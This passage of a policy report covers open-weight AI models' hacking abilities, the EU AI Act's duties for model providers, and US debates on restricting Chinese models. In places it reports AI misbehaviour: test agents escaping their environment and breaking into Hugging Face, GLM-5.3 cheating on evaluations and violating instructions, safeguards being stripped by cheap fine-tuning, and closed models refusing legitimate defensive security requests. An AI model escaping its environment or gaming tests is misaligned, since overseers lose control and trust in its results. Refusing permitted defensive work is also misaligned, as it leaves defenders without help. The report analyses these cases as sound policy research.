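| AISI, main simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
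| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| agentlab-fun | GLM-5 | Closed frontier | 5.7 months |

Epoch AI's average lag for general ability, four months, is at the bottom of this range. In AISI's earlier tests, open models released from January to September 2025 trailed by 6 to 10 months, so the gap has narrowed. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders. AISI made little effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it may have slightly overestimated the lag.

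According to agentlab-fun, the length of the hacking tasks that leading models can complete has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. An open model that is 5.7 months behind the best closed model can therefore handle tasks about half as long.

Lower cost can make up for some of this. Each full run on AISI's simulated networks cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker who can retry cheaply might choose a weaker model, although extra attempts won't help if the model always gets stuck at the same step. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that falling costs were a large part of security researchers' concern about GLM-5.2.

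### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model, was much better at hacking than earlier models when it appeared in April 2026. AISI warned that its figures could not be used to predict how soon open models would match it. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, less than five months after Mythos Preview appeared.

Fasano and colleagues tested GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview at Anthropic. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference that could be due to chance. In a second test, on 100 tasks from open-source software, GLM-5.3 took full control of the program in 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview in 6%. GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero.

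Anthropic regards the rise from zero successes for GLM-5.2 to four for GLM-5.3 as crossing a threshold, but the sample is small. If the two models were equally able, GLM-5.3 would get all four successes by chance about one time in sixteen. A practical trial makes Anthropic's reading more convincing. A researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer.

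CAISI had also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open model for hacking, so Anthropic is not the only source of the concern. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by security firm Irregular but violated instructions in separate evaluations. Testers therefore need to check how the model reached an answer as well as whether the answer was right.

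GLM-5.3 is still well behind newer closed models. Baptista and Chen report Z.ai's own comparison with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. GLM-5.3 was slightly better at finding flaws but worse at turning them into working attacks, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. In a six-hour test, it completed 130 attack-development tasks to Mythos 5's 247. GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score is much higher than the 12% success rate in Anthropic's test, presumably because Z.ai's score gives credit for partial progress.

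GLM-5.3 therefore adds little to what organisations with access to Mythos 5 can do. It adds much more for people who previously had only GLM-5.2 or a closed model with working safeguards. That group includes criminals, so the added risk of misuse depends on how much GLM-5.3 lets them do that they couldn't do before.

### What the critics reply

Nathan Lambert has defended open models since Llama 2. According to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the hosting company Donweb's blog, he noted on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the GLM-5.3 model. He thinks this weakens the case for banning open models.

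It is a fair reply to anyone who predicted immediate disaster, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and investigators often can't tell which model an attacker used. Anthropic could report the espionage campaign because it could see what its customers were doing. Nobody can monitor models running on private machines this way, so the public record will tend to show more misuse of closed models than of open ones.

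When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert had also objected, according to 4o4-ai's summary, that having the weights is not enough without the computing power and software to use them well. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, is too large for a laptop, but at 4 bits per weight it would fit on two of the largest Nvidia chips, which cost about $30 an hour to rent. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, expects criminals to start selling access to open models and the software for running attacks with them, as they already sell malware. Buyers would then need neither the hardware nor much skill.

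### Commercial interests

Most of the leading participants in this dispute have a commercial interest in its outcome. A Newsroom America article (2026) presents it as a contest between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. More open models would mean more buyers for Nvidia's chips, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain if governments restricted open ones.

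OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with leading hacking skills would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, his warning came only weeks after OpenAI's own test agents escaped their environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On the other side, several of Kapoor's co-authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

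These interests are a reason to seek confirmation of the findings rather than dismiss them. AISI sells no models, and its results support the claims that the danger is real and that a gap remains. CAISI doesn't sell models either, but it belongs to a government that competes with China.

### What defenders can do with a few months

AISI argues that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare, because they can use the best closed model to find and fix flaws before an open model with similar ability appears. If open models stay about five months behind, defenders get about that long to prepare for each new level of ability.

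A few months may be enough to write a fix but not to install it everywhere. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the lag is four months and that finding a flaw and writing the fix takes two. If half of the remaining machines get the fix each month, a quarter of all machines are still vulnerable when the open model arrives. If it takes three months for half of them to get it, 63% are still vulnerable.

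Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. Anthropic's test on Chrome's engine measured the next step, building an attack on a known flaw. According to Lawfare, AI is shortening the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is used. Organisations therefore gain most from measures that don't depend on knowing the flaw in advance, such as updating automatically, replacing equipment that no longer receives fixes, and limiting how far an intruder can move within a network.

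The time helps defenders only if they can use the strongest models. Saxe complains that governments and companies have restricted those models while attackers can freely download ones that are nearly as good. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's scheme for giving trusted organisations access to Mythos Preview, partly addresses this. When one of these organisations finds a flaw in widely used software, everyone who installs the fix is safer, including people who never had access to the model. But a company's private software doesn't benefit unless someone with access examines it.

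Open models' lag behind closed ones may not last. If an open model overtook the closed ones, defenders would have no time to prepare, and Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing and outside audits for such a release. Even a long lag would help less against biological weapons, because software updates cannot stop them.

### Open models in the hands of defenders

Open models can also help defenders directly. After OpenAI's agents broke in, Hugging Face sought help with its defence from closed models, didn't get it, and used GLM-5.2 instead. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* describes this case and a similar one, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused a team's security requests. Fable 5's safeguards had flagged a request to scan a program called OpenWorker for flaws.

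Such refusals are hard to avoid because a request to find flaws looks much the same whether it comes from a system's owner or an intruder. Kapoor and colleagues raised this problem in 2024 as a limit on how well closed developers can detect misuse. They also expected automated tools to help defenders more than attackers, since defenders know their own systems and can examine them first. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help people secure their systems, but conclude that it significantly increases what attackers can do.

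Developers of closed models can reduce the problem by checking customers' identities and letting approved defenders make requests that the filters would otherwise block. A large bank should get approval easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may not. An open model could be the volunteer's only practical choice, although someone looking for a way to attack that software can download the same model.

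## What the law asks of those who release and modify open models

A company that sells access to a closed model trains and hosts it, sets the rules for its use and can switch it off, so a regulator or an injured customer knows whom to approach first. *Responsibility follows control* describes how open weights separate those roles. One organisation trains the model, a site such as Hugging Face distributes it, another organisation fine-tunes it, and yet another builds it into a product. They may all be in different countries.

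### Who answers for a released model

The European Union has gone furthest in assigning duties to those who release and modify models. Its AI Act of 2024 places most duties for a model on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. The European Commission enforces these rules, and its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets them, but only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

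Under EU law, a developer that uploads a model to someone else's download site is still the model's provider, wherever the developer is based. The developer can avoid being the provider by clearly barring use of the model in the EU. A company that then builds the model into a product for people in the EU becomes the model's provider instead.

| Who | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Developer | Provider of the model, with the duties described below |
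| Download site | Not the provider of models that others upload |
| Modifier | Provider of the modified model only if the change is large |
| Product builder | Responsible for the product, for example for telling people that they are talking to an AI |
| User | Mostly outside the rules for models, but some uses are banned |

These are duties towards regulators, but someone who wants compensation has to rely on liability law, which the guidelines don't cover. The EU's new product liability directive applies to products sold after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim without proving negligence. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a fine-tuned model would usually be safe from these claims. A company that builds such software into its own product, like a repair assistant based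 on that model, can still be liable. It is less clear how courts will treat developers such as Meta, which give weights away but earn money from related business.

In the United States, claims over harm involving open models depend mostly on state negligence and product liability law, which courts developed long before such models existed. A developer could argue that the harm was caused by a criminal's deliberate misuse rather than by the release.

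### What a licence can enforce

A licence lets a developer sue people who break its terms. This works best against companies that are easy to find and have money to lose. Moonshot, for instance, can see which large hosts advertise Kimi K3 and demand that they sign the separate agreement its licence requires. It cannot see what people do with K3 on their own machines. A licence that bans military use also will not stop an army that is willing to ignore it.

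The legal basis for these licences is also uncertain. Open-source licences normally rely on copyright, which generally protects works by human authors, but software sets a model's weights automatically during training. If courts decide that copyright doesn't cover weights, a licence could still be a contract. It would bind only those who accept it, so someone who got the file from a third party might have no obligations to the developer.

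Businesses have more reason than anonymous users to obey licences. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Cooley, warns that open-weight models raise different legal questions from hosted AI services and traditional open-source software. A company that uses a derivative model should check both the original developer's terms and the modifier's. In the EU, the licence also affects the developer's duties.

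### The AI Act's duties and the open-source exemption

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a rule of thumb, the Commission includes any model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, and took more than $10^{23}$ arithmetic operations to train. For most language models without divided feed-forward layers, a good estimate of the operations is

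$$C \approx 6PD,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. For models that run only some of their experts, $P$ is roughly the number of parameters used per token.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what providers of these models must do:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give documentation to companies that build on the model;
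- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training;
- appoint a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep either set of documentation or appoint a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, because publishing weights reveals little about the training data.

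To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The European Commission says limits based on the number of users, or a requirement to get a separate commercial licence, disqualify a model. The Llama 2 and K3 licences would therefore fail, but the MIT licence DeepSeek chose for R1 would pass.

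The exemption is easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI, which also covers training code and data. The Commission accepts some licence restrictions if they are proportionate and address a significant risk to safety or fundamental rights. It also lets developers verify who downloads a model, provided they don't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin.

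A model loses the exemption if it poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, and the Commission can designate others. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, though it can argue that the model isn't capable enough to pose such a risk. The provider must also test the model against attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

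By the formula above, training Switzerland's Apertus took about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, which is below the threshold, while the largest Llama 3.1 model took about $3.6 \times 10^{25}$, which is above it. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would exceed the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, only slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3. The exemption therefore mainly helps developers of small and medium-sized models, and many of the strongest open models probably don't qualify.

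Some of the extra duties don't suit open models well. Protecting the weights from theft matters before release, but not afterwards, when anyone can download them. A developer may also never hear about incidents on other people's machines, so it will have fewer to report than the host of a closed model.

### What changed in 2026

The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of older models, including Llama 2 and R1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand information, examine a model, order the provider to reduce risks and, in serious cases, have the model withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If Meta's quarterly advertising revenue of $59.36 billion held for a full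 year, 3% of the total would be about $7 billion.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions, but it has begun using its formal powers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent providers its first formal requests on 24 August.

The EU also amended the Act in July, postponing the main rules for high-risk AI systems, such as certain uses in employment, to December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, the new date is August 2028. The law firm Steptoe notes that the amendment did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

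The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers systems intended for this purpose, and others that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. It also applies to people who use a system to make the material.

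This matters for open image models, which have made such abuse much easier. The regulation's explanatory text says that safeguards should account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". It doesn't settle whether a short fine-tuning run is a significant modification. When people get around a safeguard, what the provider must do depends partly on how it released the system, and the text gives open-source release as an example.

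### When fine-tuning makes someone a provider

The Commission treats someone who modifies a model as the provider of the modified version only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a change meets this test if it took more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens, so

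$$C \approx 6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (2 \times 10^{12}) = 8.4 \times 10^{23},$$

and a third of that is $2.8 \times 10^{23}$. Suppose the heat pump company fine-tunes the model on 20,000 job notes of 500 tokens each, or 10 million tokens in all. Full fine-tuning would take about $4.2 \times 10^{18}$ operations, and low-rank adaptation about two-thirds of that. Even the larger figure is some 67,000 times below the line.

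The difference in cost is just as large. In one of its worked examples, the Commission assumes that an H100 chip runs at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At that speed and $8 an hour per chip, the company's run would cost about $19. Reaching the threshold would cost about $1.3 million and require roughly 670 billion tokens of text, a third of what Meta used.

If a modifier doesn't know how much computation training the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of $10^{25}$ floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for any other. A modifier who exceeds the threshold has to document only the modification and its training data. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the modifier takes on the extra duties.

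The Commission chose a relative threshold so that small and large models would be treated alike. Training on the same amount of new text takes more computation on a larger model, so large models would reach a fixed limit with less new text. The relative threshold is therefore a reasonable measure of how much new data a modifier has used, which is what the copyright policy and training summary are about.

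The amount of compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much more dangerous the model has become. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent on removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals would buy about $10^{21}$ operations at the same price and speed, roughly one-thirtieth of the lower of the two fallback thresholds. But a group that trained Llama 2 70B on 700 billion tokens of harmless text in European languages would become a provider.

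The Commission's test leaves some room to correct this, because using a third of the original computation only indicates a significant change. But the *General FAQ* tells developers that most fine-tuning won't make them providers. A hobbyist who publishes an altered model may also fall outside the definition of a provider, because it requires a commercial activity.

For models with systemic risk, that leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how modifications above it would change the risk. This implies that the provider should foresee the effects of modifications below it. Before releasing a model, a developer could meet that expectation by fine-tuning a copy to cause harm, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

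### American policy before Kimi K3

The US federal government first considered whether to restrict the publication of weights at all. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions. It advised the government to monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

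In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights. The Trump administration told officials in May not to enforce it. In July, its AI Action Plan encouraged open models, partly so that people around the world would build on American ones, and left developers to decide whether to release their weights.

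The plan was meant to make American models the standard, but many American companies adopted Chinese ones instead. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026), in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations with which American companies need a licence to do certain kinds of business. SiliconANGLE describes the likely effect as a ban on using the laboratories' models without a licence.

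### The July 2026 dispute

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese developers that had trained their models on the outputs of American ones without permission. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of training K3 this way, using the outputs of an Anthropic model.

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter opposing early restrictions. They accept that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace, but argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers have. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and address unlawful copying through targeted measures rather than general restrictions on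 distillation.

Google and OpenAI also signed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), but Anthropic did not. In a statement published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei said that the company had never called for a ban. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because criminals and terrorists are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures:

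- keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China;
- acting against distillation on an industrial scale;
- requiring safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

Amodei rejected the letter's assumption that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that in biology, an attacker might be able to prepare a dangerous virus quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

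Nvidia and Anthropic therefore both oppose a blanket ban but disagree about what rules there should be instead. Trump's adviser David Sacks had warned that greater scrutiny of open models could lead to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Mandatory tests could have this effect if they were expensive. Amodei's proposal limits the problem by exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Open developers would still find the tests harder to pass because the filters that protect a hosted model would not count, but that reflects a real difference in risk.

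### What Washington adopted and what it only discussed

In July, when many people expected quick action, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) said the US government seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List. By mid-October it had not listed any over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A Reuters report from 20 November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (AsiaOne, 2026), also found that officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

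| Measure | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Entity List entries for Chinese open-model developers | Considered, but not made by mid-October |
| Sanctions over distillation | Threatened in July, none by 20 November |
| Ban on Chinese models in federal agencies | Bill introduced on 1 October |
| Ban on Chinese models in the Defense Department | Part of the Senate's proposed defence bill in October |
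| Public disclosure by companies that use Chinese models | Under discussion in November |

The first of the two bills, the China FIREWALL Act, would also stop agencies from buying software that relies on restricted models, so an American company could lose its government customers because of the model inside its product. The Senate's provision would cover models from ten named companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI). It would also cover models substantially derived from theirs through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging.

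Unlike the EU's one-third rule, the Senate's approach depends on a model's origin. A modifier could train a model enough to become its provider in the EU and still have a restricted model in the United States. The word "substantially" would matter most for distillation. A fine-tuned copy has weights close to the original's, so an inspector can compare the two, but a model trained only on another model's answers may share none of its weights.

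Under the disclosure plan, companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen for customer service, would have to say on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim is to discourage use of the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal rule.

Such a notice could mislead customers unless it also explained where the model runs. Airbnb says that its Chinese models are all open and run only through approved American hosts, which is very different from sending customers' data to China. But local hosting doesn't remove every risk, as John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, points out. CrowdStrike supports his point with its finding that political topics affected the code R1 wrote.

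Congress has also applied pressure without passing a law. Moolenaar and another committee chair have written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which built one of its own models on a version of Kimi. Zhou expects even narrow procurement rules to make companies with government customers more cautious about Chinese models.

### Why Chinese companies release weights, and what could stop them

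Chinese developers have practical reasons to publish their models. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Once the weights were public, companies with more hardware could serve customers that Moonshot could not.

Open models can also help Chinese chipmakers. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that Alibaba and a platform using Huawei chips quickly made their hardware compatible with K3. Businesses that run K3 on this hardware depend a little less on Nvidia.

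China regulates AI services more tightly than the publication of weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they clearly cover a company running a chatbot there, but less clearly a developer that only publishes weights. The government could tighten control as models become more dangerous. Mark Witzke, a researcher quoted by Shen (2026), thinks Beijing may decide that models with hacking and biological abilities close to those of Claude Mythos are too risky to release, especially openly.

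Beijing also has a competitive reason to withhold models. Uren reported in July that the government was apparently considering export restrictions on AI technology, including open-weight models. Alibaba and Z.ai still published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 in August. Z.ai's two-week delay was part of its own staged release, so it is evidence of caution among developers more than of a new state policy.

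If China did stop exports, American companies could keep using the Chinese models they already had but would get no new ones. They would then fall behind unless other developers supplied new models instead. Some officials in Washington worry about this kind of dependence.

### What a ban could reach

Governments can most easily control what they buy. Contractors subject to a procurement ban want government business and can be required to declare which models they use. A government might have to apply the ban to its own systems first. Reuters reported in September that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

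A wider ban could reach companies that host models or offer them for download. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that most people get open models through Hugging Face or run them on servers from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which must obey American law. It compares a ban on dangerous models with gun control, which can make guns harder to get even though some criminals still find them.

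The comparison is fair for the largest models. Few people own the hardware to run K3, so removing it from American cloud services would cut off most of its American users. The comparison is much less convincing for a model that runs on a laptop, since one person can copy the file for thousands of others at almost no cost. Foreign hosts and download sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope, would also remain.

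A ban would be more certain to harm legitimate users than to bring benefits, because businesses would comply while people planning serious crimes would have little reason to. Brookings also warns that bans reduce the incentive to innovate and invite retaliation, and compares them to the American tariffs that keep out Chinese electric cars. These objections apply most strongly to a ban based on a model's country of origin. A ban on models that fail a safety test would target the dangerous ones, but it would have to take effect before release to do much good.

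A ban on publishing weights in the United States could also face a constitutional challenge. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption source code was protected speech, but the court later withdrew the decision. Courts have not settled whether the same argument would work for weights, which people can't read the way they read source code.

No ban could recover the copies that people already have. Open Source For You's *Open-Weight AI Leaves Washington Facing A Ban It Cannot Enforce* reports that American officials accept they cannot realistically remove or block models that companies have downloaded and run themselves. The EU's power to order a recall has the same limit. A regulator could have K3 taken off websites and cloud services, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep a copy on a two-terabyte disk.
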